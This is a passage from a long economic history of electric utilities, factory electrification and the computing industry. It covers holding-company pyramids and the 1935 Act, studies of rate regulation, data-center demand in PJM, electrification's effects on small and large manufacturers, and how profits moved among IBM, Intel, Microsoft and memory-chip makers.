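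The same borrowing magnified profits and losses. Suppose that bonds pay 5 percent, preferred stock pays 6 percent, and the utility earns $6 million. After paying its bondholders and preferred shareholders, it has $2 million left, an 8 percent return on its common stock. Half goes to the holding company, which pays its own bondholders and preferred shareholders and has $500,000 left, a 16 percent return. But if the utility's earnings fall by a quarter, to $4.5 million, only $250,000 reaches the holding company, which owes its bondholders $312,500 in interest. The holding company defaults, although the utility can still pay its own creditors.

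Promoters could also take money out of utilities by overcharging them for services. State commissions regulated the utilities but had no authority over holding companies based in other states. A holding company could therefore sell engineering or management services to its own utilities at a high price, and the commission would often count the bill as an operating cost. The Federal Trade Commission, which investigated the industry from 1928 to 1935, found that these charges sometimes exceeded the cost of the services by 50 to more than 300 percent. It also found that 151 companies had written up the value of their assets by a total of $1.4 billion.

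Defenders said that holding companies gave small utilities expert managers, cheaper loans and bulk purchasing. Small-town companies probably did benefit to some extent. The Federal Trade Commission pointed out that many independent utilities, including some owned by cities, managed well without such help, and that some utilities under holding companies were large enough to hire their own experts. It concluded that the holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good.

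Sixteen holding-company groups produced 76.4 percent of the electricity from privately owned utilities between 1929 and 1932, and three produced 44.5 percent. If the three were about equal in size, the national Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have been about 740, well below the level at which regulators today call a market moderately concentrated. The index is a poor measure of the market power that customers faced, since nearly all of them had one possible supplier, but it is more useful as a measure of how few people controlled the industry's investment and contracts.

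### The collapse of 1932 and the 1935 Act

American electricity output fell 14 percent between 1929 and 1932. Insull's main holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932. Insull fled to Greece but returned for trial, and juries acquitted him. Kshirsagar says in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the collapse cost investors more than $2 billion. The SEC counted about $1.6 billion of publicly held securities in all 53 holding companies that went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936, so the larger figure probably includes paper gains from the stock market's peak. Thirty-six operating utilities also failed, with $345 million of publicly held securities. Most power plants kept running when the holding companies failed, and cities did not lose their electricity.

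States could do little about the pyramids. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1927 that a state could not regulate the price of power sold wholesale across its border. The U.S. Congress declared in the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 that companies operating in many states were beyond the effective control of any one of them. The Act had these main provisions:

- A holding company that operated in several states had to register with the SEC and get its approval to issue securities or buy utilities.
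- It could generally own only one connected system in one region, plus closely related businesses.
- It had to remove unnecessary layers of ownership.
- Companies in a group had to provide services to its utilities at cost, and the holding company could not borrow from the utilities.

Opponents called the breakup provision the "death sentence", and the House of Representatives at first voted to regulate the holding-company pyramids without breaking them up. A companion law gave a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale sales of electricity. The SEC had largely finished reorganizing the industry by 1952, and by 1993 registered holding companies owned only about 19 percent of the assets of investor-owned electric utilities.

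The Act reduced holding companies' control over the industry as a whole, but it did not give customers a choice of supplier. It left local electric companies with fewer ways to send their customers' money to parent companies in other states.

### Did regulation lower prices?

The real price of electricity to homes fell by about four-fifths in thirty years, so buyers received a large share of the savings. Utilities charged by the kilowatt-hour, and Kshirsagar argues that they could not take a share of what their customers made with the power. But even an unregulated monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall, so cheaper electricity does not prove that regulation worked.

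In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared early-1920s electricity prices in states with and without regulation, allowing for differences in income, fuel cost, city population and water power. Prices in regulated states were lower by less than 5 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result made many economists doubt that regulation had any effect.

The study contained two errors that shrank the estimated effect of regulation. The data coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which cut the estimate to a tenth of its proper size, and a mistake with logarithms reduced it further. In the Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the corrected figures implied prices about a quarter lower and output more than half higher in regulated states. The estimate was still statistically weak, so it is poor evidence for either a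 large effect or no effect.

Comparing states at one date can also mislead. In 1978 the economist Gregg Jarrell found that the states that adopted regulation early already had low prices, and that their prices then fell more slowly than those elsewhere. A comparison made in the 1920s could therefore find low prices in regulated states even if regulation had kept them from falling further. Jarrell concluded that the utilities had captured the commissions, meaning that the commissions served the companies they were supposed to restrain. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, likewise found regulators more responsive to the utilities.

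A slower fall in prices has another possible explanation. If cities had been forcing rates too low or demanding bribes, investors would have been reluctant to build, and somewhat higher prices under a state commission might have paid for needed plants. Lyon and Wilson tested the two explanations with census data from 1902 to 1937. Prices would be higher under either one, but capture would reduce new capacity, because a monopolist sells less, while protecting investors would increase it.

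Private capacity in states without state regulation grew by an average of about 120 percent every five years. By one estimate, state regulation cut that growth by almost half. By 1937, capacity in the average regulated state would have been an estimated 75 percent greater without it. The estimated difference was 195 percent for fast-growing California and 2 percent for New Hampshire.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The simplest version of the test showed no significant effect, and the estimate for California compounds a rough figure over many years. Utilities that connected their networks might also have needed less capacity to meet the same demand. But Lyon and Wilson found that output grew more slowly too, which needing less capacity would not explain.

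None of these studies shows what an unregulated monopoly would have charged, because states without commissions left regulation to cities, which could set rates or license a competitor. The evidence suggests that early state regulation was no better for buyers than city control, and perhaps worse.

### Public power and rural cooperatives

Some communities avoided private monopoly by owning their electric systems. Municipal utilities produced about 8 percent of the country's power around 1900, mostly for street lights and trolleys. Their share fell to 5 percent by 1932, as larger private companies undercut or bought them.

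Private companies saw little profit in building rural power lines, because a mile of line cost much the same whether it served three farms or thirty. In 1932, more than 80 percent of city homes had electricity, compared with 11 percent of farms. The federal government began lending to customer-owned rural cooperatives, and it built dams and sold their power at cost to cooperatives and cities. The share of farms with electricity reached 35 percent by 1941 and almost 80 percent by 1950.

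Federal plants made more than 12 percent of the country's power by 1950, and their low prices gave the public a benchmark for private rates. Public utilities and cooperatives still serve more than a quarter of American customers. These customers have no more choice of supplier than those of a private utility, but they can vote out the people in charge. Any profit goes back into the system, to members or to the local government.

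### Wholesale markets and the repeal of the 1935 Act

Larger plants stopped bringing large savings in the 1960s. The average size of fuel-burning plants more than doubled during that decade, but the fuel they needed per kilowatt-hour fell by only about 3 percent. Electricity prices then rose by about 11 percent a year in the 1970s. Gas turbines later made plants of modest size efficient, so generation no longer looked like a natural monopoly, although transmission and distribution still did.

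Congress opened generation to independent companies in 1978 and more widely in 1992. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered utilities to carry competitors' power on their lines. Independent producers now generate about two-fifths of American electricity, and in much of the country they sell it through organized auctions. There is little sign that consumers have paid less as a result.

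Congress repealed the 1935 Act in 2005. *PUHCA's Gone* (2006) explains that FERC received limited new powers over holding companies, while state commissions lost the SEC's support. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Public Utility Holding Company Act (PUHCA)* (2002) had warned that repeal would probably bring a wave of mergers and leave a few very large companies. The number of publicly traded electric utilities fell from 98 in 1995 to 44 in 2016, but more than half the decline came before the repeal.

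*The Return of the Holding Company* (Hyman, 2017) explains why companies later grew even though sales had stalled. Regulators allowed returns higher than the interest on bonds, so companies could raise their profits by adding plant or by buying other utilities with borrowed money. Holding companies again did some of the borrowing. Modern groups have far fewer layers than Insull's, and investors know much more about them.

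### Data centers and utilities' bargaining power

After about fifteen years of little growth, demand for electricity began to rise in the mid-2020s, largely because of data centers. The effect was sharpest in PJM, the grid and wholesale market that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants to commit to being available when needed. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 the next year and $329.17 the year after, the most the rules allowed. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for the year beginning June 2025 to data centers, including some not yet built.

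Most of this money went to owners of existing power plants, since new ones take years to build. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, also bought Calpine, a leading owner of gas plants, in a deal that closed in January 2026. Utilities that own only wires gained instead from new lines and substations, which add to the assets on which they earn a return.

Utilities also gained power over the terms of connection. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators let the utility AEP Ohio require large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, which suggests many had been speculative.

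Technology companies have more bargaining power than most customers. They can choose between states, and some have built their own gas plants, as factories could in 1900, or signed long contracts directly with nuclear stations. But makers of large gas turbines had sold out years of production by 2025, which limited how many data centers could leave the grid. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would commit to paying for new plants over 15 years. Households cannot move to another grid or build a power station, and their bills included a share of PJM's higher costs wherever the data centers were.

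## Electric power in the factory: whether small or large firms gained

The utilities that sold electricity faced little competition, but their customers included manufacturers of every size, from tailors to steelmakers. Small manufacturers gained from electric power in some industries and places, but in others large ones gained at least as much. Many people had expected it to help small firms most, because a steam engine worked well only when it was big, while anyone could buy a motor to run a single machine.

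### From one engine to a motor on each machine

Most factories in the 1880s ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. As Devine describes, it turned "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

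The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric used 43 motors this way at its works in Schenectady, New York. The last step was "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and needed no shafts. It became the usual method in the 1920s. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

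Electric motors mattered most to firms that needed little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel and spread the labor of tending a boiler over few horsepower. If tending a boiler cost $500 a year regardless of the engine's size, a workshop using 5 horsepower would pay $100 per horsepower for that labor, while a mill using 500 would pay $1. By 1886 manufacturers in American cities could buy reliable motors of half a horsepower to 15 horsepower, and printers were among the first to use them.

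Many small manufacturers had avoided buying an engine by renting space in a large building where the landlord's shaft supplied the power. Once they could buy power from a utility, they no longer depended on such landlords. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and installed them free.

Devine reports that unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive and usually cost somewhat more to install, even after the saving on shafts. If a shop had ten machines that each needed up to 5 horsepower but together rarely needed more than 10, one 10-horsepower motor could run the group, while separate motors would need a total capacity of 50 horsepower. A firm with little money could electrify with group drive, but it might have to wait for unit drive, the best version.

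### Why the large gains took decades

In the 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David used electricity to explain why computers had not yet made the economy much more productive. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, David's point was that although people had light bulbs by 1879, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

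Cheaper power alone could not have made much difference, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of most factory goods. The larger gains came from rearranging the work. Without shafts overhead, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of production, lift heavy parts with cranes, and let in light through the roof. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who were enthusiastic about electric drive, so they are probably higher than the average gain.

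To get the full benefit of electric power, a manufacturer often needed a new building, preferably with a single story. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay in adopting it to factories that still worked well enough to keep. Suppose cloth costs 10 cents a yard to make in an old steam mill that its owner has already paid for. A new electric mill can make it for 8 cents, plus 3 cents a yard to pay for the building and machines. Replacing the old mill would raise the owner's cost to 11 cents, so he keeps it. A newcomer has to build a mill either way, and a new steam mill would bring his cost to 13 cents a yard, so he chooses electricity. The old mill can stay open as long as cloth sells for more than 10 cents.

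Investment was strong in the 1920s, and many firms built new plants. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital, had been growing less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright credit both electricity and changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages had risen 50 to 70 percent relative to prices, which gave every manufacturer a reason to use labor more efficiently.

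This broad improvement suggests that no single firm could keep the new methods to itself. Henry Ford's moving assembly line relied on electric power. He openly explained how the line worked, and other manufacturers copied it. But an improvement that reaches every industry can still favor the largest firms in each.

### Forecasts of a return to small workshops

The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued in *Fields, Factories and Workshops* (1899) that small producers could compete if they had access to power, and hoped that industry would spread into the countryside and combine with farming. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the American critic Lewis Mumford argued that electricity had removed much of the technical reason for giant factories, which he thought persisted because of habit and financial interests.

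Ford tried a version of the idea beginning around 1920, when his company started opening about twenty small plants in Michigan villages. Many had their own water power, and people could make car parts there and still farm. But Ford owned the plants, chose what they made and used their output in his cars. Meanwhile, his thoroughly electrified River Rouge complex near Detroit employed about 100,000 people by 1929. The company gave up most of the village plants after Ford died in 1947.

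Ford's plants show why the forecasts were only partly right. An electric motor removes one reason to put many machines under one roof, and a power line lets a factory move away from a river or a coal depot. But a large company keeps its advantages in buying materials, raising money and selling under a known brand, so it can spread its work over many small sites without giving up any control.

Small workshops did better in Japan. The economist Ryoshin Minami found that steam had mainly helped large Japanese factories, while electric motors let small ones mechanize during the 1910s and 1920s, which helped them survive alongside much larger rivals. But many small Japanese producers worked to order for merchants or bigger manufacturers, so owning a powered workshop did not always give them much control over prices.

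### Two kinds of industry in American cities

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used census tables from 1890 to 1940 to study how electricity affected industries in large American cities. A direct comparison of electrified and other factories could mislead, because well-run firms may have been quicker to buy motors. They relied on two differences that existed for other reasons. Some industries, such as flour and paper, had needed a great deal of power in 1890, while others, such as clothing, had needed little. And electricity was cheapest near hydroelectric plants, because companies could not yet send it far at low cost. They counted a county as near hydropower if a plant of at least 1,000 horsepower stood within 70 kilometers in 1912. Their equation is roughly

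growth since 1890 = γ × (industry's need for power × nearness to hydropower) + industry effect + county effect

Suppose output per worker rises 50 percent in flour milling and 30 percent in clothing in a city near hydropower, but 40 and 31 percent in a city far from it. The gap between the industries is 20 points in the first city and 9 in the second, and the difference of 11 points is the estimated effect of cheap electricity. The industry effect removes anything that helped flour mills everywhere, and the county effect removes anything that helped all the industries in one city. The estimate could still be wrong if power companies had built near places where power-hungry industries were about to grow anyway, but those industries were not clearly ahead there in 1880.

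Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs with one at the 25th. Near hydropower, output per worker in the first industry grew about 4 percent more than in the second by 1900, and 11 percent more by 1920. When they compared industries nationally, without accounting for location, they found no clear gain until 1930. They concluded that the main obstacle to earlier gains was the price and availability of electricity, rather than the need to reorganize factories.

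This conflicts with David's explanation, though both could be true of different places. A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, was running on hydroelectric power by 1894, with motors at least six times as powerful as any that General Electric had built before. Manufacturers could therefore adapt early when electricity was cheap. But the estimated early gains are small compared with those of the 1920s, so David may still be right that new buildings mattered later.

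Fiszbein and colleagues split the local industries into two halves by average output per plant in 1890. The table gives the estimated effect of cheap electricity in each half, using the same comparison as the 11 percent figure. The percentages are approximate conversions, and "uncertain" means the estimate is consistent with no effect.

| Year | Output per worker, large plants | Output per worker, small plants | Workers, large plants | Workers, small plants |
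|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | +8% | −3% (uncertain) | −8% | +33% |
| 1910 | +2% (uncertain) | +5% (uncertain) | +14% | +12% (uncertain) |
| 1920 | +14% | 0% (uncertain) | 0% (uncertain) | +48% |
| 1930 | +15% | +13% | +5% (uncertain) | +83% |
| 1940 | +9% | +10% | +21% (uncertain) | +83% |

Where plants had been large, workers generally produced more, but firms did not reliably hire more of them. Where plants had been small, total output and employment both grew strongly in most years, though in 1910 the two groups looked much alike. The size of the employment gains is uncertain. The estimate for 1920 is 48 percent, but the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to more than 100 percent.

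Fiszbein and colleagues attribute the contrast to market power. If motors let each worker make 25 percent more, a factory must sell 25 percent more to keep all its workers. That is more likely where competition forces firms to pass on the saving in lower prices than where they can keep part of it as a higher markup.

The census did not record quantities, so the economists could not measure these markups. They used plant size as a substitute, along with separate evidence from an earlier period that larger plants had higher markups. Output was also measured in dollars, so if a large firm kept its price up while its costs fell, value added per worker would rise even if each worker made no more. Some of the higher measured productivity in the large-plant industries could therefore be profit from market power.

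In a second test, Fiszbein and colleagues estimated how easily firms in each industry could ship their goods to distant customers, on the theory that a wide market lets firms grow large and gain market power. Output and employment again grew more where the theory predicted less market power. Output per worker did too, whereas in the first test it had grown more where large firms dominated. The evidence that cheap electricity created jobs mainly in more competitive industries is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made workers more productive mainly in industries dominated by large firms.

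Electricity may have changed how concentrated industries were, but the evidence is much less certain for industries with large plants than for those with small ones. In industries where plants had been small, the number of plants grew strongly by 1930 and 1940. Where plants had been large, the number often seemed to fall, but the fall was statistically significant in only one of the five census years, and which year depended on the method of calculation. Plant counts also don't show who owned the plants.

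The study covers only large cities, so it cannot test the forecast that industry would move to the countryside. About a third of the later industry-county pairs did not exist in 1890, and the comparison by plant size leaves them out. Newcomers that started an industry in a new place may have been among those who gained most from electricity.

### North Carolina's factories and their workers

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) uses reports on individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, when the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Damron followed the same mills over time and found that those that electrified increased their output per worker by about 10 percent more than the others did. Electrified mills used more power and more spindles per worker, but these additions explain little of the gain. They were no more likely to run a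 night shift, and their cloth was not noticeably better. This leaves better arrangement of the machines as the most likely cause.

Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power had almost no advantage. This supports David's view that firms had to replace the old system to gain much, although all-electric mills may also have had newer buildings and other advantages.

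Larger mills adopted electricity sooner. A mill with twice as many workers was about 3 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report. This is consistent with the case for small motors, because even a modest cotton mill was far bigger than the workshops that had been unable to afford steam. Among other kinds of factory in 1915, those owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. Among factories in the same industry with the same amount of capital, the gap was only 3 points. Money seems to have mattered more than the legal form of the business. Factories with little capital waited longer to electrify, as did those more than 30 kilometers from a hydroelectric plant.

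The mills did not hire significantly more workers when they electrified. Wages rose by about 4.5 percent for the best-paid men and 3 percent for the best-paid women, but the lowest-paid workers got no clear increase.

For other industries, Damron compared all factories and also followed 1,140 of them from 1915 to 1920. According to the paper's text, wages were 16 percent higher and output per worker more than 30 percent higher in electrified factories than in others, but the estimates in its table imply gaps of about 48 and 72 percent. Such large gaps probably reflect other differences between the factories. Changes within the 1,140 factories are a better guide. When one of them electrified, its output per worker rose by about 25 percent and its average wage by about 17 percent.

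Suppose a worker made $2,000 of goods a year and earned $600. By these estimates, output would rise to about $2,500 and the wage to $700. The worker gets $100 of the extra $500, and the rest goes to materials, machines and profit. Labor's share of sales falls from 30 to 28 percent, close to Damron's estimate, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The two studies' findings on skill are hard to reconcile. In the cities, Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity reduced the share of jobs held by craftsmen and increased the share held by less skilled production workers, mostly where plants had been large. Damron found that the best-paid workers gained most, and took this as a sign that electricity made skill more valuable. Both findings could be true if factories hired more unskilled workers while paying a few skilled ones more, but neither set of records covers both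 jobs and wages in enough detail to check.

### Whether new companies displaced old ones

The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau compared electrification, which they date from 1894 to 1930, with the computer era. In both periods, companies joined the stock exchange, left it and merged at unusually high rates. They found that companies joining the exchange around 1900 were about as young as those that joined in the 1990s. They argued that the new technologies were too valuable for companies using them to wait long before raising money from the public.

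This suggests heavy turnover among large companies, but a new listing was not always a new business. US Steel was new to the exchange in 1901, yet it combined firms that had dominated steel for years. Electric motors are unlikely to have caused the merger wave that produced it, because they drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1899. Stock listings also leave out the small private firms that Kropotkin had in mind.

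Cotton mills are a clearer case of newcomers gaining on established firms. Of the 136 North Carolina mills that opened after 1919, 117 used electricity, and some of the others had taken over older factories or were in towns where no other mill had electric power. By 1929 North Carolina's mills bought 77 percent of their power from utilities, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, which had many more old mills. Cotton manufacturing was moving from New England to the South during these years, and newer buildings may have helped the southern mills. But wages were also much lower in the South, and the move had begun before most mills there had electricity.

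## Computing: profits moved from the machine to what stayed scarce beside it

In 1929 a cotton mill could buy power by the kilowatt-hour without owning a generator. Until the 2000s few firms bought computing that way. Most bought or rented a machine and then spent heavily on programs and training for it. As machines became cheaper, profits moved several times from one kind of supplier to another.

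### How fast computing got cheaper

Nordhaus measured computing speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. To price a machine's work, he charged 10 percent a year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, spread the total over 2,000 hours of use, and added running costs. By this method, a $1,000 computer costs 10 cents an hour before electricity.

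Until the Second World War, calculating machines improved by only about 3 percent a year, much like the rest of the economy. The cost of a computation then fell by about 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47 percent a year from 1980 to 2006, when it halved about every 13 months. Nordhaus gives these declines as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent.

Coyle and Hampton found that ordinary processors got cheaper much more slowly after that. Converted to the same kind of percentage, the average annual fall was 36 percent from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent from 2005 to 2015 and 3 percent from 2015 to 2022. Graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, still got about 17 percent cheaper each year in that last period.

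Both series track the prices buyers paid, so progress would look slower if a chipmaker kept more of its cost savings. To explain the slowdown, Coyle and Hampton point to physical limits on how much power a chip can use before it overheats. But Intel had almost no competition in server processors for most of the 2010s, so market power may also explain a little of it.

### Why chipmakers need so many customers

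A chip factory uses light and chemicals to print circuits on round slices of silicon (wafers), in hundreds of steps. The silicon is cheap, but the machines are expensive. The type that prints the finest patterns costs roughly $200 million per machine, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. A leading factory cost about $100 million in the mid-1980s and costs $20 billion or more now.

If a $20 billion factory is out of date after five years, it costs $4 billion a year. At its full output of 600,000 wafers a year, the factory adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer, and at half that output it adds $13,300. With 500 good chips on each wafer, that is $13 a chip in a full factory and $27 in a half-empty one. Carnegie ran his blast furnaces hard for the same reason, to spread their fixed cost over more output.

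Practice also lowers costs. In a 1994 study of memory chips, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that a chip's cost fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. The largest producer therefore tended to get further ahead, although its rivals also learned from its output.

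Around 2001, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. Now only three can: Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC. The chip market grew enormously over those years, but the output a manufacturer needed to keep its cost per chip competitive grew faster.

### IBM and the cost of leaving it

In the 1950s a company that outgrew its computer usually had to rewrite its programs for the next one, even if IBM made both. IBM ended this in 1964 with System/360, a family of mainframes (large central computers) that could all run the same programs. A customer could start with a small model and move to a larger one without rewriting its programs, but switching to another maker's computer still meant rewriting them.

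Suppose it would cost a bank $500,000 to rewrite its programs for a rival's computer, and a computer lasts five years. IBM can then charge the bank up to $100,000 a year more than the rival charges for an equally good machine. Cheaper hardware strengthened this hold because it encouraged customers to write more programs, which made switching more expensive.

IBM had about 70 percent of the American computer market in the late 1960s, and seven much smaller companies had most of the rest. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,000. Two of the seven left the market, General Electric in 1970 and RCA in 1971. RCA had designed its computers to run programs written for IBM's, but it could not match IBM's costs or reputation.

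Gene Amdahl, who had helped design System/360, posed a stronger challenge. From 1975 his company sold mainframes that ran IBM's own software, so customers could switch without rewriting their programs. IBM had to cut prices and bring out faster models. It still earned $6.6 billion after tax on sales of $46 billion in 1984, a margin of about 14 percent. The US government sued IBM for monopolization in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982.

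### How minicomputers got around IBM

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) introduced its PDP-8 minicomputer in 1965 for about $18,000, when even a small IBM System/360 cost over $100,000. DEC's buyers were mostly laboratories and engineers who wrote their own programs and owned no IBM software, so IBM's main protection against competitors did not apply to them.

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of the industry and concluded that the important competition was between platforms rather than firms. A platform here is a set of standard parts and programs that buyers and sellers build on together. Direct attacks on an established platform usually failed because its users had invested too much in it. But a platform could succeed through what they call indirect entry, in which it started with a new kind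 of customer, improved there for years, and then took business from the older platform.

DEC was the second-largest computer company by the late 1980s. Around 1990, networks of small computers began doing work that had required a mainframe, and IBM lost almost $16 billion between 1991 and 1993. Small computers also hurt DEC, which sold itself in 1998 to Compaq, a company that began in 1982 as a personal computer maker.

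### The IBM PC and its copies

IBM released its personal computer in August 1981. It finished the design in about a year by buying most of the parts from other companies. Intel supplied the processor, and Microsoft supplied the operating system, the program on which all the others run. Microsoft kept the right to sell that operating system to other computer makers.

The main part of the PC that IBM owned was a small built-in program that connected the hardware to the operating system. Compaq wrote a new program that did the same job without copying IBM's code. Its first machine went on sale in early 1983, and many other companies followed. In 1987 IBM tried to win back control with a new design that rivals could not freely copy, but most buyers kept choosing copies of the old one. IBM's share of world PC sales fell from around a third in the mid-1980s to about 8 percent in 1995.

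Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, argue that dominant firms such as IBM and Microsoft often fail to lead the next era of technology because their old and new businesses have to share assets, such as reputation and customer relationships, that each needs to use differently. IBM's PC group did well while it was almost independent, and less well once it had to fit in with the rest of the company.

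By 1997 buyers could treat one maker's PC as a substitute for another's, but not the processor or the operating system inside it.

| Company | Product | Share of its market | Sales | Profit after tax | Profit per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaq | Personal computers | about 13% | $24.6 billion | $1.9 billion | $8 |
| Intel | PC processors | more than 80% | $25.1 billion | $6.9 billion | $28 |
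| Microsoft (year to June) | PC operating systems and other software | more than 90% of operating systems | $11.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $30 |

Compaq, the largest PC maker, had about the same sales as Intel but little more than a quarter of its profit. The market concentration index was well under 1,000 for PC makers and above 8,000 for PC operating systems.

Intel gained its position partly by ending an arrangement that had protected its customers. IBM had insisted on a second supplier for the processor, so Intel licensed its design to a competitor, AMD. When Intel introduced the much faster 386 processor in 1985, it refused to share the design, and AMD had no copy to sell until 1991. In late 2005, in an example from Nordhaus, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer built around it cost $809.

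Microsoft's advantage came from the programs other developers wrote for Windows. They wrote for it because most users had it, and users bought it because it ran the programs they wanted. Microsoft also charged many PC makers a fee for every computer they shipped, whether or not it contained Microsoft's operating system, so a PC maker that installed a rival's system paid for both systems. Microsoft agreed to stop charging this way in 1994 to settle a government suit.

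The judge in a later antitrust case found that Microsoft could probably have sold the Windows 98 upgrade profitably at $49, but charged $89 because its study showed that this price would bring in the most revenue. A firm with close competitors could not have chosen between those prices.

Buyers still got most of the benefit of cheaper computing. If Intel had given up its entire 1997 profit, its prices would have fallen by 28 percent, about as much as the cost of computing normally fell in six months.

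According to Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, most of the economic forces it reviews, including switching costs, economies of scale and complements, tend to raise concentration in technology industries. These forces raised concentration in processors and operating systems, but hardly at all in PC assembly, where anyone could buy the standard parts and programs.

Neither Intel nor Microsoft kept this position in phones, which began as a separate market with different chips and software. Intel missed that market almost entirely and later fell behind in manufacturing. It lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in 2025. Microsoft did much better by selling cloud services, renting out computers and software over the internet.

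### Whether profit moves to the next layer

Generalizing from cases like the PC, Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor argued in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) that when one layer of an industry becomes interchangeable and its profits disappear, an adjacent layer usually becomes more profitable. Christensen called this the conservation of attractive profits. In their explanation, while products are not yet good enough for their users, a firm that designs all the parts together can make a better product and charge for it, as IBM did. Once the product is good enough, customers prefer a cheap one that anyone can assemble from standard parts. Its quality then depends on a few of those parts, so their makers can charge more.

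The earlier example, in which buyers take 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, shows why this can happen. Here the product is a computer with an operating system. The hardware costs $30 to make, and each additional copy of the software costs nothing.

| Which layers have close competition | Price of the whole product | Hardware profit | Software profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
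| Neither | $76.67 | $544 | $544 | $272 |
| Hardware only | $65 | $0 | $1,225 | $612.50 |
| Both | $30 | $0 | $0 | $2,450 |

When neither the hardware maker nor the software maker has competitors, each adds $23.33 to the price and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. If competition brings the hardware price down to $30, the software maker can charge $35 and sell more. Its profit more than doubles, and buyers also gain.

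Firms therefore have a reason to make their complements cheap, as the software developer Joel Spolsky argued in a 2002 essay. In the 1990s Intel sold complete circuit boards that let small PC makers keep up with Compaq. Google gives phone makers its Android operating system for free because it earns money from searches on the phones. IBM spent heavily on Linux, a free operating system, while selling the services and machines that companies used with it.

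But profit lost in one layer need not reappear in another. If both layers are competitive, buyers get all the gains. The claim also doesn't specify which adjacent layer will gain, though the winner is easy to identify afterward. It is more useful as advice to look for whatever is still hard to replace than as a forecast.

### Memory chips

Memory chips are a good test of Christensen's claim because they are among the most interchangeable products in computing. Makers follow common standards, so a PC maker can usually replace one company's chip with another's. If the claim is right, profit should have moved from memory chips to a neighboring business.

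Intel sold the first successful DRAM, the main type of memory chip, in 1970, and had most of the market for a few years. Japanese companies then built large, efficient factories. A glut in 1985 cut prices by well over half in less than a year, and Intel left the business to concentrate on processors. Nearly all the other American makers left too, and by the late 1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's DRAM.

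Korean companies overtook the Japanese the way the Japanese had overtaken the Americans, by continuing to build during slumps when others could not afford to. About twenty companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, followed in 2012 by Elpida, which combined the DRAM businesses of several Japanese companies. Micron, an American company, bought Elpida the next year. Since then, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have had more than 90 percent of the market. In late 2025 their shares were roughly 33, 33 and 26 percent, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,850.

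Interchangeability helped cause this concentration. In each slump, makers kept their factories running, prices fell toward marginal cost, and the firms with the lowest costs or the richest parent companies lasted longest.

Nail makers had fought similar price wars without ending up with three firms, because a nail factory was cheap to start and a closed one could soon reopen. A memory factory takes years to build, costs well over $10 billion, and falls behind within a few years unless its owner buys new machines. Elpida's factories survived its bankruptcy, but Micron took them over, leaving one fewer rival to cut prices. The main newcomer since then, China's CXMT, had state support.

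Between 1999 and 2002, the memory-chip makers Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida also secretly fixed the prices they charged large computer companies. They later paid more than $700 million in criminal fines in the United States.

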